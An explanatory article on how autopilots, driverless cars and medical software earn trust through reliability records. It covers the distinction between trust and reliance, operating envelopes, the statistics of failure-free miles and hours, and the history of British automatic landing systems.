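# How autonomous systems earn trust through their reliability records in aviation, driving and medicine

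## What does it mean for an autonomous system to earn trust?

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, and makes the decisions it involves, without a person directing each step. Examples include autopilots, driverless cars and some medical software. Much of what they do is safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill or seriously injure people. Hardly anyone who depends on such a machine can inspect it thoroughly, so pilots, officials and passengers judge it partly by its reliability record. This record compares the machine's failures so far with its exposure, which is the number of hours, miles, landings or patients in which it could have failed.

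In Air Facts Journal's *The Strangest Instrument Approach I Have Ever Flown*, an airline pilot describes approaching San Francisco when fog had cut visibility at the near end of the runway to 600 feet. Pilots may land by hand only when visibility along the runway is at least 1,800 feet, so the autopilot had to fly the approach and land the plane. Passengers on such a flight cannot see the ground, and few of them could name the equipment steering the plane. The crew know much more, but they too depend on the autopilot for the last few seconds, so both groups need good grounds for trusting it.

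Autopilots' record of many flights without a crash is decent grounds for trusting them, but this explanation combines several ideas that engineers and psychologists have good reason to distinguish.

### The machine and the people who depend on it

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework for AI, describes a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in safety-critical systems for nearly 40 years, warns in a column for Communications of the ACM against using reliability as a stand-in for safety. She gives the example of a gun, which is both reliable and safe when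 someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves. In a crowded mall the same gun is just as reliable, but firing it would be an atrocity. Safety depends on the machine together with its surroundings, so a count of successful shots in the desert can't show whether the gun is safe to fire elsewhere.

NIST treats reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, along with others such as security and accountability. Tate (2021) gives a more practical definition in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. He considers a system trustworthy if it dependably does its job well when people use it correctly, dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and will dependably be used correctly by the people it is meant for. A car that drives itself for hours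 and then suddenly needs a bored human to take decisive action fails the last condition, however good its software is the rest of the time.

All of these are properties of the machine and its use, whereas trust is a state of the person. In their 2004 research review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a human or a machine, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is the act of leaving the task to the system or following its advice.

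Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because reliance also depends on things like workload, confidence in one's own skill, and whether there is time to switch the automation on. In the fog landing, the crew must use the autopilot if they are to land at all, whatever they think of it, and a frightened passenger relies on it as much as a calm one. So figures on how often people use a system are weak evidence of how much they trust it, and even weaker evidence that they should trust it.

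### What trust can rest on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether it is being used as they intended.

A reliability record on its own is evidence about a system's performance and little else. Suppose a captain knows only that autopilots of this type made the last 10,000 landings without a serious failure. She cannot tell from this record whether tonight's conditions resemble those of the earlier landings. It helps her to know something about the process. The aircraft follows radio signals from equipment at the airport, so it can land in thick fog, but it cannot land automatically on a runway without the right equipment. It also helps to know the system's purpose,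 including the conditions it is meant for. *Landing blind* (Thomas, 2015) gives the wind limits of the Boeing 747-400's automatic landing system as 25 knots for headwind and crosswind and 10 knots for tailwind. A 35-knot crosswind is outside those limits, so the 10,000 landings are little evidence that the system would land safely in it.

Lee and See also report that trust based only on reliable performance is more fragile than trust based on an understanding of motives. They cite a 1985 study of relationships between people, so applying the finding to autopilots is an analogy, since an autopilot has no motives, although its designers did. The analogy seems plausible, because someone who knows only about past successes can't tell whether the first failure is a fluke or a sign that conditions have changed.

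### Too much trust, too little, and the average

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting it where it would help, often after a run of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without considering the effects on the people left working beside the machine. Lee and See connect misuse and disuse to trust. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after their navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Distrust falls short of what the system can do and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual capability.

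An overall success rate is not enough to calibrate trust in a machine. In an invented example, a machine succeeds at its task 99% of the time by day and 80% by night. The person using it would succeed 92% of the time at any hour, but she knows only the machine's average.

If day and night jobs are equally common, the machine's average is 89.5. She compares it with her own 92 and does everything herself. This is the right decision at night, but by day it is disuse, and she makes seven more errors per 100 jobs than the machine would. If nine jobs in ten are by day, the average rises to 97.1, although the machine hasn't changed. She then hands everything over, and at night she is misusing the machine, which makes twelve more errors per 100 jobs than she would. If she had known both the day and night figures, she could have used the machine by day and her own judgement at night. She would then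 have got 95.5 jobs in 100 right with the even mix, or 98.3 with the mostly daytime one. Both results are better than leaving everything to the machine or doing it all by hand.

She judged the machine's average reliability correctly, but her trust does not follow changes in its capability from one situation to the next. Her trust therefore lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity.

It also follows that more trust is not always better. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, on a questionnaire about trust in technology, "I trust it completely" should count as a possible sign of overtrust, and that the healthy range runs from moderate trust to "I mostly trust it". The 938 respondents had watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or payments but had not used the systems, so their scores describe expectations. More fundamentally,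 whether complete trust is a mistake depends on what the machine can do, which no questionnaire measures. Complete trust in the invented machine would be wrong on about one job in a hundred by day.

### Operating envelopes and degrees of automation

Engineers deal with the night-time problem by allowing the machine to work only where it is good enough. The conditions for which a system is approved make up its operating envelope. For an automatic landing, the envelope includes wind limits and a suitably equipped runway. For a driverless car it might be certain mapped streets in certain weather, and for prescribing software, a list of drugs. A record earned inside the envelope may be worthless outside it. Leveson gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was safe in that launcher. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

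For cars, the envelope goes by the name of operational design domain, and it is one half of a full description of a system. The other half is how the work divides between machine and person. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from an association of engineers, distinguishes six levels:

| Level | What the system does while switched on | What the person does | Envelope |
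|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most warns or briefly intervenes | Drives | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Limited |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Limited |
| 3, conditional | Does all the driving | Stays ready to take over on request | Limited |
| 4, high | Does all the driving and handles its own failures, for example by pulling over | Nothing; anyone aboard is a passenger | Limited |
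| 5, full | The same as at Level 4 | Nothing | Wherever and whenever a typical driver could manage |

The hands-free highway systems that General Motors and Ford sell are Level 2, and Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US motor insurers fund.

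SAE International explicitly says that a higher level in the table does not mean a better system. Airport shuttles running on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder job. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the system is designed to achieve, and no set of tests could conclusively verify it. Calling a car "Level 4" therefore describes the manufacturer's intent and gives no information about how the car has performed.

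A prototype built for Level 4 keeps that label even while a test driver sits behind the wheel ready to take over, so its safety record reflects the car and driver together. If such a car makes a potentially fatal mistake once every 10,000 miles and the test driver catches 99 of every 100, the two together will crash about once in a million miles. Anyone who took this for the car's own record would overestimate its safety a hundredfold. Supervision can also make the car look less safe than it is, since a test driver can grab the wheel at the wrong moment and cause a crash that the car would have avoided. A log of the driver's interventions would help separate the car's performance from the driver's, but someone would have to judge what the car would have done without each intervention.

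Separating driverless from supervised operation takes work. IIHS counted 89 crashes involving Waymo vehicles between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Of these, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under supervision. Federal reporting rules do not require companies to disclose their mileage or whether a human was driving during those miles. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

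Pilots also supervise the autopilot when it lands in fog. In an automatic landing at San Francisco, the captain must be the designated pilot flying. Flight Deck Friend's *Can Planes Land in Fog?* explains that crews also practise low-visibility operations once a year, including faults that force them to abandon the approach close to the ground. So the landing record that might reassure a passenger reflects the combined performance of the autopilot, the trained crew and the equipped airport.

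### Whose trust?

The people with a stake in that landing do not all need the same evidence. The operator, here the captain, has training, experience of how the system behaves and a view of the instruments. She needs to know when to leave the system alone and when to take over on this runway tonight, and a mistake could endanger her too.

A regulator decides for a whole fleet and will rarely be aboard. The regulator needs what Tate calls assurance, which is enough justified confidence in a system's trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. This usually comes from an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments, each with its evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for the intended use. A regulator can err by letting a dangerous system through or by keeping a useful one out, and the people harmed by the second error are much harder to identify.

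The exposed public includes passengers, as well as pedestrians who never agreed to share a street with a driverless car. They bear the physical risk but have almost no first-hand evidence, so their trust is mostly second-hand. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they know nothing about because of the education and regulation behind the profession, and a passenger's trust in an autopilot is probably similar. Public trust also responds to things a regulator would ignore. Tate recalls that when American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This was worth nothing as engineering evidence, but it was not absurd to take it as a sign that people who knew more were willing to share the risk.

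### Can designers build trust in?

Tate thinks trust is not a feature of the machine. On this view, companies and officials are wrong when they speak, as they often do, of building trust into autonomous systems, usually by making them transparent or able to explain themselves. An explanation that helps an operator decide when to take over will not generally satisfy a regulator or reassure a neighbourhood's residents. Developers also cannot predict in the workshop how people will behave around a system, so finding a way of using it that customers, users and the public can appropriately trust will often take much trial and error with those people.

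Tate largely accepts that designers can build trustworthiness into a system. He argues that the use of some coming systems is limited less by a lack of trustworthiness than by our limited ability to understand and characterise it. He offers no measurements to support this claim, which suits the Pentagon office that commissioned the paper. The argument that trust should follow once testing has demonstrated trustworthiness is weaker, because a demonstration has to persuade particular people. Tate's third condition, that people will employ the system correctly, also depends on behaviour that a laboratory may not reproduce.

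Leveson is more pessimistic about testing. She argues that software cannot be tested exhaustively and that tests can only compare it with its requirements, which were themselves at fault in the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined. She adds that virtually every accident she studied involved a system whose formal risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. This does not show how often such assessments are right, because accident reports cover only systems that had accidents. Her point about requirements still holds. If the engineers never thought of a situation, their tests and simulations will not include it, and it will first occur in real operation, with people aboard.

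## How much operation without failure does it take to show that a system is safe?

Real operation eventually produces situations that the engineers never thought of, so a long run without failures is some evidence of safety, even for someone who shares Leveson's doubts about testing. The strength of that evidence depends on how rare the failures have to be, and if they have to be as rare as fatal crashes, it is weaker than most people would guess.

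### The rule of three

Suppose that a fleet of driverless cars kills people at a constant average rate of λ deaths per mile, and that what happens in one mile has no effect on any other. The number of deaths in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, and the chance of no deaths is e^(−λn). This chance falls as λ rises. If the fleet drives n miles without a death, statisticians by convention rule out any rate at which the chance of doing so was less than 5%. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 and solving for λ gives the highest rate not ruled out, −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, this is about 3/n, a result called the "rule of three".

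In the United States, 32,719 people died in motor vehicle crashes in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The paper discloses that Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate 200 times that of human drivers.

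The target is much harder to meet in aviation. Critical equipment in civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, so the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement is still fairly modest. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from that equipment alone, and each aircraft has many other critical systems.

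The "95% confidence" in these claims means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a run this long without failures would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, because that also depends on how plausible its safety was before the run. The 95% level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence when it tests components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, while 99% confidence would require 422 million.

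### Showing that a machine is better than people

The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet 20% safer would have a 9% chance, and even one ten times safer would have at least one death about a quarter of the time. After one death, a fleet could still show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, but it would need to drive 435 million miles in total. After two deaths, it would need 578 million.

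Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles are needed when failures do occur. The table gives these mileages for deaths and for two less serious kinds of event, with the rate for human drivers per 100 million miles in brackets.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is at most the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
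| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the cars beat human drivers, if they really are 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars really are 20% safer, the mileage in the bottom row gives the test an 80% chance of showing it. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%.

These distances are enormous because chance makes small counts vary a lot for their size. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause three deaths on average and the safer cars 2.4. The actual count for the cars would typically differ from its average by one or two, which would hide a difference of 0.6. Over 11 billion miles, the averages are 124 and 99, and chance moves the count by only about 10. Because this variation grows more slowly than the count itself, halving the gap between the cars and people roughly quadruples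 the distance needed. For cars only 5% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock calculate a distance of 215 billion miles, which would take their 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

A regulator could require only evidence that cars are no more than 20% worse than human drivers, expecting them to turn out better. Kalra and Paddock mention this kind of test without working out the mileage, but their formula gives about 2.8 billion miles for cars that are in fact 20% safer. That is a quarter of the mileage needed to show that the same cars are better than human drivers, because the gap between their true rate and the rate to rule out is twice as wide.

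The time needed also depends on the size of the fleet. With 10,000 cars instead of 100, driving the 11 billion miles would take about five years instead of 500. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove their cars safe by driving them before release, and this still holds, since a company with 10,000 cars on the road has in effect released them. The mileage of a commercial fleet such as Waymo's matters so much because no test programme could have supplied this evidence, and the public bore the risk while the company gathered it.

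### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

Aircraft software would take even longer to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

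Even if testers chart how a program improves as they fix bugs and extrapolate the trend, showing that it is safe can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which programmers had removed bugs from a program until its chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

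Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one project's data, raising the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much testing. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running time. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem either, because no feasible test could show that they fail independently.

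Programs that rarely have to act are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and testers can check each response in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.3 years of testing for the same one-in-a-billion target. This exception doesn't cover the flight control systems that worried Butler and Finelli, which take about ten inputs every second.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

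Littlewood and Strigini also asked how likely a system that has worked so far is to keep working, which is closer to what a passenger wants to know. They used Bayesian statistics to answer this, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in.

If an observer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without a failure, her probability density for the rate λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). This density is highest at zero and falls faster with λ the longer the run has been. For a known λ, the chance that the system survives another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this chance over all possible rates, weighted by the density, gives t₀/(t₀ + t).

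An observer who has seen a system run without failure for some period has an even chance of seeing it run without failure for the same period again. After 1,000 hours without failure, she has a 50% chance of seeing another 1,000, a 91% chance of another 100, and a 9% chance of another 10,000. She would have to watch a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

This result depends somewhat on how the prior represents ignorance. Another common choice of prior gives low failure rates more weight and raises the even chance to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a change of this size hardly matters, because the gap between the reliability passengers need and what observation can show is several orders of magnitude. If testers can run a system for only 1,000 hours and want an even chance that it will then run for a million without failure, they must essentially believe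 that it will before they start.

That belief might come from the developer's track record, but the record would have to be very long. If a company used the same method on ten earlier systems and all met their targets, an observer with no other information should give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. That leaves about an 8% chance of missing it, which is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

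Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, standing by its main message but rejecting a common reading of it. Other writers had taken them to mean that nobody could justify a claim beyond a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can pay for. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that marks its results were correct. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. These arguments still don't make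 it feasible to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours for complex software that runs continuously.

### What evidence from before the first mile can add

Before a car goes on the road, its makers have run simulations and verified at least some of its parts. An observer who starts from ignorance ignores all of that evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for counting it without claiming to know more than one does. Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

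An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and engineers can rarely justify all of those probabilities. They may be able to defend a single statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". Infinitely many sets of prior beliefs fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after testing, so anyone who accepts the statement can be at least that confident in the system.

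Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. If nobody dies in testing, then in the worst case the car either barely meets the goal or is slightly worse than a human driver. A company that starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test driving has to multiply the odds by 2.1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and 69 million such miles are enough. A company that starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is very close to what a company starting at 50% would need.

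Driving 69 million miles without a death is a weak test of safety, because a car no safer than a human driver would have a 47% chance of passing it. Most of the final confidence in the car existed before road testing began. By the same arithmetic, a company that starts out 95% confident needs no road testing.

If the earlier evidence is wrong, the company can therefore end up far too confident. Suppose it claims 90% confidence beforehand, but its simulations and checks justify only 50%. After 69 million death-free miles, it will announce 95% confidence when only 68% is justified. If the earlier evidence justifies only 10%, the correct figure after those miles is 19%. The company could not detect the mistake from the driving record, which is the same in every case.

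Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, for example one that brings the car to a safe stop. Such a subsystem does not need to use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The suggestion is sensible, although they add that the subsystem's chance of success depends on the situations that the machine-learning software gets the car into.

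Any figure as high as 90% warrants caution. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to specialists in dependable computing, Strigini (2025) described the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are improbable enough as "so often wrong", though he did not attribute this to wickedness. One of the researchers behind the conservative method wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list of safety engineers, that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the confidence one can have beforehand. The method's main benefit may be that it forces a company to state its prior confidence as a number, so that a regulator can ask where it came from.

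### How the assumptions break

All these mileages are based on the assumptions that the software and the conditions stay the same, that failures are independent, and that somebody reports every failure. None of these assumptions is quite true in practice.

Driverless cars often get new software, and strictly speaking each update restarts the count of miles driven without failure. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the same version of the software as the claim covers. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars drives about 22 million miles a year. If its owner updated the software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles, and a month without a death would show only that the fleet's death rate was less than about 150 times that of human drivers.

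It is hard to know whether a particular fix helped, although most presumably do, and throwing away the old record after every small fix seems too strict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, that the new fault could do unlimited harm, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. They also cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to make things worse as better. Zhao and colleagues note that the redesign required after a fatal crash could make the fatality data obsolete, leaving the company with a death on its record and little idea of how far the record applies to the new car.

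A company can partly justify counting miles driven with earlier versions of its software. If simple safety subsystems provide most of the safety and do not change, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learning software evolves. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because new software changes which mistakes the subsystems have to catch. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that carries evidence over from the old version to the new one, assuming that the change was an improvement. This can save many miles of driving, but the company needs good grounds for the assumption.

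Operating conditions also change, and software can fail when it moves to a new environment, as happened with the Ariane rockets. Littlewood and Strigini say engineers have no good measure for comparing how demanding two environments are. The human benchmark depends on which vehicles it covers. A footnote in RAND's edition of Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* explains that the US death rate includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out would lower the human rate, so autonomous cars would need to drive more miles to match it. The benchmark also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and 173 million miles without a death would have been enough to match it, about 100 million fewer than in 2013.

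The assumption of independence fails when many miles share the same hazard. If a kind of ice storm that the cars cannot handle occurs on one day in a thousand, a fleet that drives 275 million miles in 300 days has a 74% chance of never meeting one. For this hazard, the fleet's exposure is 300 days, however many cars were out. By the rule of three, 300 days without such a storm are enough to conclude only that these storms occur on fewer than one day in a hundred.

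*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a conservative Bayesian analysis to show that an assessor who doubts that successes are independent will eventually lose confidence as failure-free operation builds up. A long run of successes could mean that the system is reliable, but it could also mean that each success makes the next one likely, as when a car keeps repeating the same easy trip. In the worst case, the second explanation fits better as the run gets longer. A few scattered failures can help, because they would be unlikely if successes came in long, connected runs. Enough further operation can then bring the assessor close to certainty. A perfect record should therefore prompt questions about how varied the operation was.

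Incomplete reporting makes a driverless fleet look safer than it is when the missing events are its own, and more dangerous by comparison when they are human drivers' crashes. If a company conceals the only death in 275 million miles, the upper limit calculated from its published record is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, but the true limit is 1.73, which was the death rate for US drivers in 1994. Deaths are hard to conceal, however, and for milder events the gaps are mostly in the human figures. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but suggest that the true number may be nearer 382, because many drivers never report a crash. If human drivers report only half their crashes and a driverless fleet records all of its own, a fleet as safe as human drivers will appear to crash twice as often.

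### Crashes as a stand-in for deaths

Soon after RAND's figures came out, the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Reported crashes are about 170 times as common, so a useful record builds up much sooner. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), Bishop argued that seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. Reading from RAND's graph, he estimated that 1 million miles would be enough to show a crash rate at least as good as a human driver's. A hundred cars could drive that distance in a year.

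Fewer crashes mean fewer deaths as long as the number of deaths per crash stays about the same. A large drop in crashes is decent evidence of fewer deaths even if that number rises somewhat. If driverless cars crash 80% less often than people, their crashes would have to be more than five times as deadly on average before total deaths rose above the human level. A drop of 10 or 20% is very weak evidence, because a small shift toward deadlier kinds of crash could offset it.

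The kinds of crash could well change, since a machine does not make the same mistakes as a tired or drunk driver. A car might avoid nearly every parking scrape and still occasionally fail to detect a truck stopped across a highway. Seat belts and airbags also don't protect pedestrians. Some dangers may not show up first as minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new source of crashes, and an attack on a whole fleet could kill many people after years with no sign of the risk in the number of minor crashes. The only direct way to measure deaths per driverless crash is to count deaths, which again takes hundreds of millions of miles.

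Counting injuries is a compromise between counting deaths and counting minor crashes. Events closer to the outcome that matters leave less guesswork in the comparison, but they take longer to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a system would need 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers, or 161 million miles in total to show that the rate is 20% lower.

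Disengagements, the moments when a test driver takes control from the car, happen often enough to track from month to month. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast them, which can help a company plan its testing. But they consider disengagements a misleading and potentially dangerous measure of safety. Fewer disengagements may mean that the car has improved, or that its drivers have come to trust it and no longer notice when they should step in. If regulators judge companies by this number, companies will also have a reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

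## How did aviation come to trust automatic flight?

In the 1960s, British engineers who wanted airliners to land themselves in fog had to prove that fatal accidents would be rare enough. The Air Registration Board, which certified British civil aircraft, required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be below one in ten million. The head of the government's Blind Landing Experimental Unit said in a 1960s address, *The necessity for all weather operations*, that no one had yet attained this level of safety. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would have taken 30 million automatic landings without a fatal accident. Western-built jet airliners made only 1.8 million flights in 1965, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026). At that rate, reaching 30 million would have taken nearly 17 years, even if every flight had landed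 automatically.

The engineers therefore measured how often individual parts failed, arranged the parts so that one failure would not cause a crash, and calculated the risk that remained. They sought approval on this basis rather than by counting landings.

### Autopilots that check each other

Just before touchdown, a pilot may not have time to notice and correct a steering error by the autopilot. The simplest protection is to do each calculation twice and compare the results. If they disagree, the autopilot disconnects and the pilot takes over. This is good enough when the pilot can see the runway. In thick fog, the aircraft needs an autopilot that keeps working after a fault, which engineers call fail-operational. Brown and Gurney, in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, recall that experts in many countries considered such a system essential once visibility along the runway fell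 below 400 metres.

If two autopilot channels disagree, comparing them shows that one is wrong but not which one. The Hawker Siddeley Trident, a short-haul jet, eventually had three channels, so that two could outvote a faulty third. The Vickers VC10, a long-haul jet, had two autopilots, each with its own monitoring equipment. Lumsden explains in *Autoland Development for the VC10* that if this equipment found a discrepancy in the autopilot flying the aircraft, control passed automatically to the other. The makers had expected two monitored autopilots to be cheaper and lighter than three channels, but the difference turned out to be small.

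*The development of Automatic Landing*, an account by a former member of the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, dates the unit's first full demonstration to July 1950. Airline passengers waited another 15 years, until 10 June 1965, when a British European Airways Trident carrying 80 passengers made an "autoflare" landing at Heathrow, a week after the Air Registration Board had approved the equipment, according to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965). The flare is the moment just before touchdown when an aircraft raises its nose to slow its descent. The VC10's engineers also automated the flare first and left the pilot to steer left and right, partly so that pilots could gain confidence before landings became fully automatic. The FAST Museum dates the first genuinely blind landing on a scheduled passenger flight to November 1966.

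### What a second autopilot adds

Suppose an autopilot fails once every 1,000 hours, and a failure is dangerous only in the last 36 seconds before touchdown. Since 36 seconds is a hundredth of an hour, a dangerous failure will occur in one landing out of 100,000, which is 100 times the Board's target rate. If the aircraft has two such autopilots and they fail independently, both will fail in those 36 seconds only once in 10 billion landings, which is a thousandth of the target rate.

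This result depends heavily on the two autopilots failing independently. If just 1% of one autopilot's failures also disable the other, both will fail about once in 10 million landings. That is 1,000 times as often as the first calculation suggested, and it uses up the Board's whole allowance, leaving nothing for problems with wind, pilots or the airport's radio beam. Shared failures also reduce the benefit of better autopilots. If each autopilot failed a tenth as often, joint failures would become 100 times rarer if the failures were independent, but only about ten times rarer if 1% of them still disabled both.

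Two autopilots can fail together if they share a power supply or if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. The VC10's designers gave each autopilot its own power supply, its own circuits from the pilot's controls and its own connections to the machinery that moved the control surfaces, but the two were still not independent. When the first autopilot disconnected, the second was very often slightly out of step with it, and the jolt of the changeover to the backup made the second disconnect too, even though no shared part had failed.

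Service records can supply some of the numbers for this kind of calculation. BOAC, the British long-haul airline, operated 17 Super VC10s. If each flew 3,000 hours a year with both autopilots running, the fleet would accumulate about 100,000 autopilot-hours each year and, at the invented rate above, about 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate fairly well. Showing that fewer than 1% of failures hit both autopilots would take about 300 failures in a row that hit only one, which means three years of flying. Showing that fewer than 0.1% do would take 30 years. For anything lower, engineers have to rely on arguments about the design.

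### Fog, wind and simulated landings

Even when nothing breaks, an automatic system can land an aircraft too hard or too far along the runway. BOAC's first VC10 trials included more than 150 automatic touchdowns. By the rule of three, 150 good landings show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% go wrong. The third aircraft tested then floated too far before touching down, because aircraft of the same type differ slightly in their aerodynamics. The engineers had to reprogram the flare computer to tolerate these differences.

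Engineers made thousands of test landings affordable by simulating them. In a hangar, they measured how a real aircraft and its autopilot responded to control signals, and they added mathematical models of turbulence and of noise in the airport's radio beam. They then used test flights mainly to check whether the simulation had predicted the aircraft's behaviour correctly.

Regulators also set wind limits for automatic landing. They cleared the Super VC10 to land automatically in winds of up to 25 knots, with a tailwind of at most 10 knots. The 25-knot limit covered more than 98% of the winds at Heathrow. During certification, test crews had landed successfully in crosswinds of 28 knots and tailwinds of 12, so the limits left some margin.

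International rules divide approaches into categories by visibility. In Category I, the pilot must see the runway or its lights from at least 200 feet up, and in Category II from at least 100 feet. Category III covers everything lower, including landings in which the pilot sees almost nothing before touchdown. Airlines had to qualify for each category in turn. *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) reported that the Tridents were cleared only for Category II nearly six years after their first automatic landing with passengers. Their airline was using flight data recorders to help it qualify for Category III.

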